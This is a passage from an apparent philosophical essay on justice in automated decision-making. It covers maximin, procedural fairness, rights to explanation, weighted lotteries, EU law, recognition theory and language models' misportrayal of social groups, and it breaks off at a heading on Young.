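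On this view, the auditor would ask the developer how each group fares under every version it could have deployed. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes a family of objectives ranging from maximising total welfare to maximising the welfare of the worst-off. A developer could use these to show how much everyone else would lose with each step towards favouring the worst-off. If a small loss to the others would have helped the worst-off group a lot, the developer should explain why it didn't choose that version, though the auditor couldn't call the model unjust on this evidence alone.

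Some experimental evidence supports using maximin inside a system. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* built it into the decisions of software agents in simulated harvesting, and the worst-off agent did better than in societies of agents without it. But the simulation included everything that happened to its agents, while a bank's system covers only part of what happens to its customers, who also deal with landlords, employers and the tax office.

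For most models the rough guide seems the best option, if the auditor also asks whether the people rejected by a model lose out elsewhere. Maximin may leave everyone worse off when the losses are spread around, as it did with Mira and Tom, but it probably helps when the same people keep losing. To find out which is happening, she would need records of how the same people fared with lenders, landlords and public agencies. One company is unlikely to have such records, and people may not want anyone to assemble them. Without them, she could use what the political theorist Jon Elster called local justice, which *From fair predictions to just decisions?* recommends as a source of principles for particular allocation systems. For a hospital's model, that might mean asking whether the patients with the greatest medical need are treated first.

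## Procedural justice in automated decisions

A hospital that wants to treat the patients with the greatest medical need first still has to identify them, and the model it uses will sometimes be wrong. Procedural justice concerns how the hospital decides, what it tells a patient it turns away, and what she can do if it made a mistake.

Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. A perfect procedure has an independent standard for the right result and is certain to reach it. His example is a cake that several people should share equally. If whoever cuts it has to take the last slice, she will cut it evenly. An imperfect procedure has an independent standard but can miss it. A criminal trial ought to convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful jury sometimes convicts an innocent person. A pure procedure has no independent standard, and any result is fair if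 people actually followed a fair procedure, as when gamblers make fair bets.

Most automated decisions use imperfect procedures. In a benefits system, for example, the rules determine whether a claimant qualifies, and the model only estimates whether they do. A program that checks whether someone is over 67 and earns less than a fixed amount comes close to a perfect procedure, if its records are correct. A lottery among equally needy households is a pure procedure.

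A lender might treat its model as a pure procedure and argue that a low score is fair because the model scored everybody the same way. That argument works only if there is no fact about who will repay, but the lender bought the model to predict who will repay. Hiring is harder to classify because people disagree about whether there is a best candidate before the employer chooses its criteria.

### Why the procedure matters

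One reason to care about procedures is that good ones lead to fewer mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes two versions of this view. In one, the legal scholar Richard Posner wanted procedures to minimise the combined cost of errors and the procedure itself. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 400 claims a year, and each wrong refusal costs society 500. If hearings would prevent half the errors, they would save 100,000 a year but cost 150,000, so on Posner's view the agency shouldn't hold them.

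Dworkin objected that a person with the law on her side is entitled to win even if society is worse off as a result. A wrong decision does her a moral harm, and the state can't simply weigh that harm against its savings. But he didn't think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible. Voters may decide how much to spend on accuracy, as long as everyone runs the same risk of a wrongful decision. An agency whose model misjudges one group more often than another would have trouble meeting that condition.

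Others think that fair procedures also matter in themselves. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that officials in a legal procedure should inform and consult the person they are deciding about, because she isn't an object. Relational theorists add that people learn from officials' behaviour whether their society values them. These theorists draw on research by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, which indicates that people care about a fair procedure independently of whether they win. The research dates from 1988 and 1992, so it is mainly evidence about dealings with human officials. It also shows what people value, which may differ from what institutions owe them.

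The two views can lead to different designs. To explain a decision by a model too complex to interpret directly, engineers often change its inputs slightly, watch how the output changes, and build a simpler model that behaves similarly in that case. Several such approximations may fit equally well and contradict one another. If procedures matter only because they prevent errors, an inaccurate explanation is nearly useless, since a claimant may spend her appeal disputing a factor that barely affected the decision. If the aim is to let her take part in an argument, a plausible reason might be enough, since judges also give reasons without reporting the psychological causes of their verdicts. But this standard seems too lenient for models, because lawyers can hold a judge to her stated reason in the next case, whereas an explanation of a model's decision does not constrain the model's later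 decisions.

### What a fair procedure requires

Consistency means applying the same rule to everyone in the same position. Software usually does this well, though a model that is continually retrained may treat March's applicants differently from April's. But a consistent rule can be a bad one. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) describes an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The program calculates that she earned 1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and sends her a debt notice.

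The inputs to an automated decision should be accurate and relevant. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) discusses NarxCare, an American system that estimates the risk that a patient will misuse prescription drugs. NarxCare failed this requirement because it treated visits to several doctors, long journeys and cash payments as warning signs. These facts may all be accurate, but not relevant to the risk of misuse, when a patient has a complicated illness, lives far from a specialist and has no insurance.

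People also need to be told that a model will be used to decide their case, or already has been, while they still have time to respond. Notice without reasons does little good. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received letters that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing. A useful reason states the rule and the fact that decided the case, which is mostly what someone with two weeks to appeal needs to know. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's ICO, also covers responsibility, safety, fairness and the effects on wider society.

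A chance to be heard means the person affected can submit evidence the system doesn't have, preferably before it stops her payments. An online form doesn't give her that chance if none of its options fits her situation. Her evidence should then go to an impartial reviewer who can see the whole file and overrule the model. Running the model again on the same record is not a review, and neither is a check by an official whose manager penalises disagreement with the score.

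If the decision was wrong, corrective justice requires whoever caused the loss to make it good, however well off the victim is. A rich borrower whom a bank overcharged by mistake has the same claim to a refund as a poor one. The agency should repay the money, correct the record, tell anyone who received the wrong data, and compensate for further losses such as a missed rent payment. As Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, a faulty program affects many people at once, unlike a bad judge, who affects only the people in that judge's court. An agency that discovers one false debt calculated from averaged income should therefore reopen every case it decided that way. If it waits for appeals, it will repay mainly the people who have the time and confidence to complain.

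### A right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes influencing the rules, planning how to meet them, and challenging mistakes afterwards.

1. Some institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. They are fair and legitimate only if those people can advocate for themselves.
2. Opaque rules and models threaten this ability.
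3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

The third step needs the most defence, because evidence of unfairness might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. He applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same information wouldn't have known what to do with it. They would first need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

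Good explanations are also hard to provide. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and writing a personal one for everyone would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and the reasons for them, and providing experts who help people use this information for free, much as caseworkers do. An expert who sees hundreds of cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or administers entitlements, Vredenburgh would prohibit models so opaque that people can't learn how to comply.

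Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They claim that explanations are unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose a wrong decision, but think these cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of social and scientific policy.

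Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three related problems with a right to have automated decisions explained. It may be impossible to identify which factor made the difference in a complex model. People often want to know why that factor counted, and a program has no reasons of its own. Providing explanations would also expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced. Taylor would instead judge systems by their outcomes. If a lending model consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, however the model works.

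The second problem is less serious than it looks, because the agency that adopted the program does have reasons, and Vredenburgh wants it to give those. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret, but that seems a good argument for requiring companies to disclose them.

The Australian case gives each side some support. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistakes without learning how the program had processed their own records. This fits Vredenburgh's view that a general rule is often enough, and suggests that publishing the rule once can achieve much of what an individual right would. An audit of outcomes might have shown that many of the debts were false, but a woman with a debt notice would still have needed to know whether hers was. Vredenburgh seems right about entitlements that people can claim and appeal. The argument is weaker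 for a single employer's decision, and Vredenburgh points out that discrimination law requires employers to justify their hiring methods only when there is evidence of unfairness.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Health services often can't pay for everything, and people disagree about which patients should have priority. Norman Daniels and James Sabin therefore proposed a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which has four conditions.

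- **Publicity.** The service publishes its limits on care and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance.** Those reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge decisions, and the service can revise its policies when new evidence appears.
- **Regulation.** Someone makes sure that the service meets the other three conditions.

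Heinrichs argues that the relevance condition needs amending, because research on algorithms has shown that a procedure can be sensitive to facts it never uses. The problem existed before AI. An American policy on kidney transplants aimed to gain as many health-adjusted years of life as possible from each organ. A kidney lasts longer when the donor's tissue matches the patient's, but most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations. Fewer people of colour therefore received transplants, although the rule did not use race and every reason for it was medical. A later policy gave matching less weight, so more kidneys went to people of colour, but the health gain from each kidney was smaller.

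Heinrichs would require health services to measure how their criteria affect different groups before relying on them. Predictive models can help. Researchers who examined a model trained on past spending, for example, found how far its records understated Black patients' needs. Others tested NarxCare's criteria and found that they fell most heavily on women, people of colour, rural patients and the poor. Another method estimates how hard it would be for each person to get a score reversed. A service could use it to check whether appealing is harder for some groups.

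This is a sensible amendment, but it wouldn't settle the kidney case. Two fair-minded people could know exactly how each policy affects everyone and still disagree about how many years of life to give up for more equal access. Alex Friedman made a similar objection to the original theory, arguing that people who accept the same reasons may weigh them differently. Heinrichs acknowledges that measurement can't show which criteria are just. The measures may also be distorted if the groups concerned didn't help design them.

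### Lotteries for unequal claims

If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, drawing lots seems fair. The philosopher John Broome extended this idea to unequal claims. He thought it implausible that a patient should have an equal chance when her claim is equal but no chance when it is slightly weaker. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply his theory to allocations that use machine learning models. In their basic lottery, a person's chance in each draw is the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of the claims still in the draw.

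Suppose five charities each have one grant to give, and all use the same model to score three applicants.

| Applicant | Strength of claim | Chance in one lottery | Chance of winning none of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| Omar | 0.3 | 30% | 17% |
| Pia | 0.2 | 20% | 33% |

If every charity picks the applicant with the highest score, Nora gets all five grants. With five separate weighted lotteries, Pia has a two-in-three chance of getting at least one grant.

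The benefit of a weighted lottery is smaller when nobody can win twice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose Nora, Omar and Pia apply to two charities that each give one grant, and nobody can take both. With a shared ranking, Nora and Omar get the grants. With a weighted lottery, someone still goes without, but Pia has a 49 percent chance of getting a grant. Whether this is fairer depends on whether chances matter in themselves, and some philosophers think only the final result does.

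Brad Hooker argues against Broome that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone with a trivial claim while another patient dies. Jain and colleagues respond with partial lotteries, which give some places directly to people with the strongest claims and fill the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, a partial lottery reduced decision-makers' expected benefit by about 2 percent. With more than two decision-makers, the proportion of people whom all of them rejected fell by over 20 percent.

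They also used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to select the quarter of people whom models rated most likely to stay out of work for a year. Only 63 percent of those selected did. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced the success rate by 0.8 percent. This is a better argument for lotteries than Broome's, because it doesn't depend on whether chances matter in themselves. If the scores near the cut-off barely distinguish people, ranking them by those scores is already fairly arbitrary.

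The details of the lottery matter too. Some research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can fund a proposal and reject a clearly better one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes making a proposal's chance of funding rise gradually with its score, so that a small change in one reviewer's mark can't change that chance much.

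Jain and colleagues would not randomise criminal verdicts, because a court must judge each defendant separately. A lottery would also be wrong for a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies.

### Legal rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest significant decisions that a computer makes alone and ask for a human to intervene. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision was made, mainly so that they can contest it. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, this right doesn't cover systems that only assist a human judge.

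Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that assist human decision-makers. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and relies on certain "high-risk" systems, including many used for benefits, credit and hiring. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also lets people lodge complaints, but gives them few other procedural rights.

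It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so the delay arguably doesn't affect it. But it covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, so claimants probably shouldn't count on it before December 2027.

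Neither EU law defines a good explanation in much detail. Ankolekar's *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* points out that neither specifies what a meaningful explanation of a medical recommendation requires. American credit law is narrower but more concrete, since lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing someone credit.

### Fair procedures with bad results

A good procedure can still exclude the worst-off people, as happened in the city that ranked housing applicants by years of unbroken employment. An appeal won't help the applicants the city refused, because it applied its rule correctly. They need influence over the rule itself, which is one reason Vredenburgh counts having a say in rule-making as part of self-advocacy.

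Explanations can also make people accept decisions they should challenge. Critics of what they call procedural fetishism worry that explanations lend legitimacy to systems that don't deserve it. For example, a profiling system that discriminates by ethnicity might come with an explanation that never mentions ethnicity. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) objects that current explanations mostly describe how a system works, but people who want to challenge a decision need to know what is supposed to justify it.

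An agency could test whether its explanations help by sending them to only some claimants, then having independent reviewers check a sample of refusals from both groups. If the explanations work, the agency should end up reversing more of its wrongful refusals in the group that received them. If that group is merely more satisfied and appeals less, the explanations may be placating people. Even good explanations won't help much when people can't appeal, or when there are very few ways to get something valuable. In the second case, Vredenburgh suggests that creating more ways to get it may be better than giving everyone detailed advice about the rules.

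## Recognition and how AI systems depict social groups

Reasons and appeals help people when an institution has decided something about them, but an AI system can also wrong people just by describing them. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked GPT-4 for the immigration views of an American with impaired vision. One answer focused on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", although people with impaired vision presumably form opinions about immigration in much the same way as everyone else.

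Representational harm is harm that a system does through the way it depicts a group, for example by stereotyping it or leaving it out. It is hard to describe as a bad distribution, since it can occur without anyone losing a loan or a job. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness*, argues that theories of equal distribution explain why a model shouldn't cost one group money, but not why it shouldn't reinforce a social ranking of groups. Theories of recognition take that ranking as their starting point.

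### Respect and esteem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, premodern societies honoured people based on their rank. Modern societies split honour into respect, which is supposed to be guaranteed, and esteem, which people have to earn through their achievements and may fail to win.

For most of history, men treated women rather like children, who had to follow a community's rules but couldn't help make them. This denied women respect, and equal legal rights are the obvious remedy. Claims to esteem are harder to meet. The philosopher Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need" and argued that a state that ignores cultural differences may in practice impose the majority's culture on everyone. But he saw that nobody can supply esteem on demand, because praising a tradition without knowing anything about it is condescending. By this reasoning, a chatbot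 that calls every culture rich and vibrant gives nobody esteem. Taylor asked instead for openness, and for a presumption that a tradition with a long history contains something valuable.

It is also unclear who could decide what deserves esteem in a society whose members value different things. Any official judgement might express only the majority's taste. Rawls thought it was enough for everyone to respect a person and for some people, such as friends or fellow members of a club, to esteem her.

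Fraser takes a position between Taylor's and Rawls's. She denies that everyone has a right to esteem, because such a right would make esteem meaningless, but she thinks everyone has an equal right to pursue it under fair conditions. The conditions are unfair if, for example, institutions routinely belittle whatever they associate with women. Women then face extra obstacles, and so do men who take up work that people think of as feminine. Fraser's view is the easiest to apply to AI, because it doesn't require a model to praise anyone.

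### Is standing a good to distribute?

Some philosophers treat social standing as a good that a society distributes. On their view, we can compare people's shares of it much as we compare their incomes. Young objected that respect is a relationship, and Fraser adds the counterexample of a Black Wall Street banker who has plenty of money and full legal rights but can't get a taxi to stop for him. A list of his goods and rights wouldn't show what is wrong.

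A defender of distribution could add standing to the list of goods to be distributed. Fraser replies that this only renames the problem, and makes it harder to notice when a policy improves people's incomes but damages their standing. For example, a new benefit might raise claimants' incomes but lower their standing if the public comes to see them all as scroungers.

Honneth treats unjust distribution as a failure of recognition. In his view, respecting people as equal citizens includes giving them the basic goods they need to use their legal rights. He considers pay a matter of esteem because it reflects how much a society values each kind of work. He gives the example of some jobs losing status just because more women start doing them. His theory also explains why underpaid people feel insulted as well as poor.

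Fraser's counterexample to Honneth is a skilled white factory worker who loses his job because of a speculative merger. This can happen without anyone looking down on him or his trade, since the owners may make more money without the factory. Honneth's theory plausibly explains the low pay of care workers, but under it the merger would also have to count as a kind of insult, which seems forced.

Fraser concludes that nobody has yet reduced either distribution or recognition to the other, though she doesn't rule out that someone could. She also thinks that nearly every disadvantaged group suffers from both kinds of injustice, in proportions that researchers have to work out case by case.

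### Participatory parity

Fraser judges both dimensions by participatory parity, the standard that social arrangements should let all adults interact as peers. Equal legal rights are necessary for parity but don't guarantee it, so she adds two conditions.

- The material condition is that people have enough resources to be independent and to have a "voice". It rules out exploitation and gross gaps in wealth, income and leisure. Fraser leaves open how large a gap has to be before it prevents people from dealing with one another as peers.
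- The intersubjective condition is that the cultural values built into institutions express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal chance of earning esteem.

The second condition is about institutions and social practices, not private opinions. Fraser gives several reasons. If misrecognition were damage to the victim's mind, it would be easy to blame victims for that damage. If it were prejudice in other people's minds, ending it would seem to require policing their beliefs. And a person can have a valid complaint about an institution that keeps insulting her even if the insults don't hurt her.

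Software may be able to misrecognise people even if it has no attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, institutions can disrespect people because they express and reinforce the attitudes of those who design or maintain them. Nobody has to intend the disrespect. An eighteenth-century lord who treated his maid as invisible may only have been following custom. Similarly, a developer could release a model that demeans a group without anyone at the company wanting that.

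Someone who claims recognition must show that an institution's values unjustly prevent her from taking part as a peer. Engelmann and Susser explain that Fraser applies this test both between groups and within them. A law that excludes same-sex couples from marriage fails the test between groups because it ranks them below other couples. Within a group, a practice that members want others to recognise must not subordinate any of those members.

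Suppose a religious minority complains that a chatbot explains the group's faith only as hostile outsiders see it. That complaint may well pass the test between groups. But suppose the group's leaders also want the chatbot to say that the faith forbids women to work, which many of the women dispute. This demand fails the test within the group because granting it would lower the women's standing. The developer could meet the valid part of the complaint by having the chatbot explain the faith in its members' own terms and mention that they disagree about women's work.

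Some devaluation is just. A society may disparage racist beliefs, because they are incompatible with regarding others as peers. It may also keep creationists from setting a science curriculum, because their beliefs conflict with the purpose of the curriculum, but it may not treat them worse for those beliefs when they need a doctor.

The right remedy depends on the injury. Black South Africans under apartheid needed the same vote as everyone else, while Jewish voters need officials to take account of a difference when an election falls on a religious holiday. GPT-4's answer attributes too much difference to the blind person, whereas an image-labelling system that offers only "man" and "woman" fails to acknowledge non-binary people. A developer who responded to both problems by adding more detail about each group's distinctive traits would probably make the first one worse.

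### Engelmann and Susser's case against accuracy

Engelmann and Susser argue that generative AI makes recognition much more important than it was for earlier systems. A credit model assesses a person only as a borrower, whereas a chatbot can infer which groups a user belongs to and adjust its answers, describe any group's customs, and play the part of a member. Its main function is expression, and what it expresses about people usually carries a judgement.

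Developers and researchers often respond to bad depictions by trying to make them more accurate. They collect survey answers or ratings from members of a group, train a model to reproduce them, and check how closely its output matches the group's answers. Engelmann and Susser think inaccuracy is a useful warning sign but isn't the injustice itself. A depiction is unjust if it helps keep people from taking part in society as equals. A chatbot that gets the date of a festival wrong has usually just made a mistake.

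Accurate depictions can also reinforce stereotypes. When the scholar Safiya Noble examined Google's image search in 2013, a search for doctors returned mostly men and one for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the makeup of both professions in the United States at the time. Engelmann and Susser argue that they still reinforced an association between women and lower-status work, which is a reason to show a more even mix than really exists. They acknowledge reasonable arguments against this and think the public should decide.

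Accuracy also requires someone with the authority to decide whether a depiction is accurate. Members of a group disagree about how others should portray them, and a company that consults them still chooses which members to ask.

Even if everyone accepted that authority, the group itself might change. Migration and mixed families make it impossible to draw exact boundaries between cultures, and members argue about which customs define them. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib compares a culture to a conversation between generations. If a developer chooses one description of a culture as the model's target, the model may pressure people to conform to the version that the culture's most powerful members prefer. Averaging the judgements of a more diverse set of raters doesn't avoid this, because the average hides their disagreement.

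The example of doctors and nurses is the strongest part of the argument. The point about disagreement is weaker, because a description that includes a group's disagreements is more accurate than one that leaves them out. A developer could train a model to report the range of views in a group and not just the most common one, although someone would still have to decide whom to survey. Recognition also raises the problem of authority, since someone has to judge which depictions lower people's standing. Engelmann and Susser argue that citizens should settle this through public debate, but citizens could also debate accuracy in public.

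The two standards often agree in practice. Suppose 60 percent of a country's doctors are men, and 1,000 people each ask an image generator for a picture of a doctor. If it always draws the most typical doctor, it will produce 1,000 pictures of men. Someone who cares about accuracy will want about 600, and someone who cares about recognition might want 500. Both will object to 1,000, and reducing it to 600 would satisfy the first and go most of the way toward satisfying the second.

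### Measuring representational harm

Engelmann and Susser classify methods of measuring representational harm by what researchers look for. Some researchers count associations across many outputs. One such study found that image searches showed women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". Others check individual outputs against a list of harms, such as labeling a photograph of a person as an animal. Still others look for what is missing, such as a group's own symbols and customs.

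Companies already sell AI-simulated people as a cheaper substitute for human participants in surveys and product tests. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence compared the answers language models give on behalf of a social group with the answers of its members. The study covered 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability, and 3,200 human participants. The researchers told each of four language models to answer as someone with a given identity, and collected 100 answers to each question. They also asked people with that identity to answer for themselves, and outsiders to answer as they imagined such a person would.

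Wang and colleagues then tested whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, based on the answers' wording, their meaning, or ratings of them. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on a question about what life is like in America, and 48 across two political questions. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

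| Identity the model was told to adopt | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to the outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The pattern did not appear when the task was to rephrase something positively or to judge whether a message was offensive. Because the measures overlap, the counts show how consistent the effect was across methods and models, but not its size.

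Wang and colleagues blame the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Wang and colleagues consider this harmful because outsiders have long spoken for disabled people. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people to study blindness, and relatives and carers have pressed for medical treatment of autism, although many autistic people would prefer less stigma and better accommodations.

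On the question about their lives, the models misportrayed white Americans more consistently than any other group. White Americans rarely mention their race, because they treat it as the norm, so much of the text about whiteness comes from other people. This result is the most interesting one for Engelmann and Susser's argument, because it is hard to see how the misportrayal makes white Americans less than peers. A developer who ranked the problems by these scores would start with white Americans, even though their standing is least at risk.

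The study also found that all four models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did on every question and nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, for instance of how hard life seemed, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. When the models answered as non-binary people, their responses often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

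Simple fixes helped only a little. When the researchers gave a model a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, without mentioning race, its answers usually moved closer to what Black participants said. Names made less difference for white identities. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's on most measures. If a company only wants a wide range of reactions to a product, it may not need to mention race or gender, because random character sketches with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal produced at least as much variety.

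These models date from 2023, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Wang and colleagues expected the problems to last as long as developers trained models to predict the most likely online text, but they made no claim about other kinds of training, so someone would have to repeat the test on newer models. The test also measures only what the models wrote. Engelmann and Susser's argument depends on how far a model's output changes people's standing, but they don't measure this either. An experiment could, for example, have managers use a model's descriptions of different groups for a month and then rate identical job applications.

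### What a developer could do

No metric can determine whether an output meets Fraser's standard, but a developer can use metrics to find outputs that people should review. The developer could ask an image generator for 1,000 images of doctors and 1,000 of nurses, ask a chatbot the same question about several religions, and search the results for demeaning labels or missing groups. As the result for white people shows, a large gap isn't always serious. Reviewers could prioritize a gap if it matches an existing social ranking and appears where many people rely on the output, such as in schools or hiring.

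The developer then needs people with some power over the result. Engelmann and Susser share Westerstrand's worry that a company keeps control of any consultation it runs. A company could give up some of that control by, for instance, letting an organisation of blind people veto a product that simulates blind customers. Young proposed a similar veto for oppressed groups over public policies that particularly affect them. A veto raises the problem within groups again, because the organisation's leaders may not speak for all its members. The company could reduce this risk by publishing dissenting members' objections.

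People outside an AI company also need a way to challenge how its systems depict social groups. The company could publish its rules for depicting groups and its test results, let independent researchers run their own tests, and answer their criticisms in public. This would at least give the public specific rules and results to debate.

Fraser admits that her account is circular. Only a fair debate can settle which claims to recognition are justified, and a debate is fair only if people already take part in it as peers. She replies that taking part in a practice is different from criticizing it, so people with low standing in the practice can still have an equal voice in the criticism. That is possible, but people whom institutions ignore are often ignored when they complain, too. A developer would probably have to pay people for their time and seek out those who don't normally respond to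 consultations.

### Does the standard give enough guidance?

Participatory parity, the standard that everyone should be able to interact as peers, can guide some of an engineer's decisions but not others. The photo app in Silva's example clearly violates it, and it explains why fixing that app's racist label is more urgent than correcting the date of a festival. Courts also apply standards such as reasonable care without a formula. But an engineer can't use participatory parity to decide whether to show 500 or 600 male doctors, or to choose between a benefits system that pays well but stigmatises claimants and one that pays less but treats them with respect. Fraser requires both conditions and gives no way of ranking two systems that each fail one.

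Another objection is that a model that depicts the world as better than it is is unreliable. Engelmann and Susser accept that reliability and trust may count against such a model. How much they count depends on the request. If someone asks what proportion of nurses are women, the chatbot should give the true figure. If someone asks for a picture of the staff of a particular hospital in 1920, a mixed group may mislead them about who was allowed to work there, and would hide the exclusion that a theorist of recognition cares about. But a request for a picture of "a doctor" isn't a question about the workforce, so a picture of a woman isn't a false answer. Developers therefore have most freedom to vary depictions when the request is generic, which is also when the model is most likely to fill in the details with stereotypes.

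### Do the social bases of self-respect already cover recognition?

A follower of Rawls could say that objecting to demeaning depictions of social groups doesn't require a new theory of justice. Rawls called self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good", and such depictions seem to damage its social bases. If so, Gabriel's argument for applying distributive justice to AI would already cover them.

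Fraser's point about psychology isn't a decisive reply. *Social bases of self-esteem* explains that a state can't directly give a person a sense of her own worth, and can only provide suitable social conditions for forming one. A Rawlsian can therefore object to conditions that tend to undermine self-respect, even if a particular person keeps hers. What counts as self-respect is less clear. Stark's *Rawlsian Self-Respect* reports that most commentators think Rawls's argument confuses two ideals of self-respect. An auditor would need to know which ideal a stereotyped answer threatens.

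*Beyond distributions and primary goods* (Hoffmann, 2017) reviewed more than 150 articles on information and technology to see how scholars had used Rawls since 1990. Most of the significant applications were about unequal shares of informational goods. An earlier study, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice* (Hoffmann, 2014), had similarly found that the standard approach dealt almost entirely with rights of access and with information as a primary good. Hoffmann thinks these scholars missed what Rawls's deeper ideas imply about the relationships that networked technology creates. She thinks the gap can be filled, and suggests using his ideas about self-respect and the basic structure. Gabriel's argument that later payments can't repair self-respect begins to do this.

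Hoffmann's suggestion seems workable within limits. Rawls's theory can account for the harm, but a Rawlsian still needs a way to tell which depictions damage the social bases of self-respect, and Fraser's test, applied between and within groups, is a reasonable candidate. The theories differ more over what to do when money and standing conflict. An agency that counts self-respect as one good among several and adds them up could conclude that a larger payment makes up for a chatbot that addresses every claimant as a likely cheat, while Fraser would say that the claimants are still owed a different chatbot.

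## Relational equality and structural injustice

Relational equality is the view that equality is more about relationships free of domination and hierarchy than about equal shares. It overlaps with theories of recognition such as Fraser's participatory parity, because contempt is one way of ranking people. But relational egalitarians focus more on power and social position than on how systems depict people. For example, if a benefits agency replaced an insulting chatbot with a courteous one but could still stop anyone's payments whenever it liked, claimants would depend on its goodwill as much as before.

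### Anderson on standing as equals

Anderson (1999) makes an influential argument for this view in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, a reply to luck egalitarians, who want society to compensate people for misfortunes they didn't choose. She thought they had lost sight of what egalitarian movements were fighting for. Those movements opposed societies that ranked people by worth and let superiors command, exclude or despise inferiors. Disabled campaigners, for example, have demanded accessible public spaces and an end to stereotypes of them as incompetent, which compensation payments don't provide.

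On Anderson's view, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct on terms the other could accept, and neither has to grovel to be heard. Shares of goods still matter, and she uses Sen's idea of capabilities to argue that everyone must have enough to escape oppressive relationships and to function as an equal citizen. Having enough votes means having the same number as everyone else, while being literate enough in the United States means being able to read English, but not obscure literary theory. She doesn't think people are owed lessons in playing cards, because being bad at cards doesn't make someone oppressed.

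This is a sufficiency rule with a reason for where to put the line, a reason the employment agency lacked when choosing among training courses. The line is still vague, since what people need to appear in public without shame varies with custom, climate and disability. A luck egalitarian could also object that two people may both be above the line while one has far less through bad luck alone.

Anderson also objects to making help depend on whether people are to blame for their problems. Her example is a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. To decide whether he deserves treatment, officials would have to judge how well he should have resisted his comrades, the advertisers and the stress of combat. She finds such judgements demeaning and intrusive, and thinks they reward people for presenting themselves as helpless. She also criticizes Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism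 because the state would hold different classes of citizens to different standards of responsibility.

Her objection would rule out even an accurate model that scored how hard benefit claimants had tried to find work. She does let the state make some income conditional on working, if people can do the work and find a job. An agency could therefore check whether someone had turned down a suitable offer. In practice, this check may be hard to distinguish from scoring effort, because a model of effort would also use refused offers.

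### Young on domination and oppression

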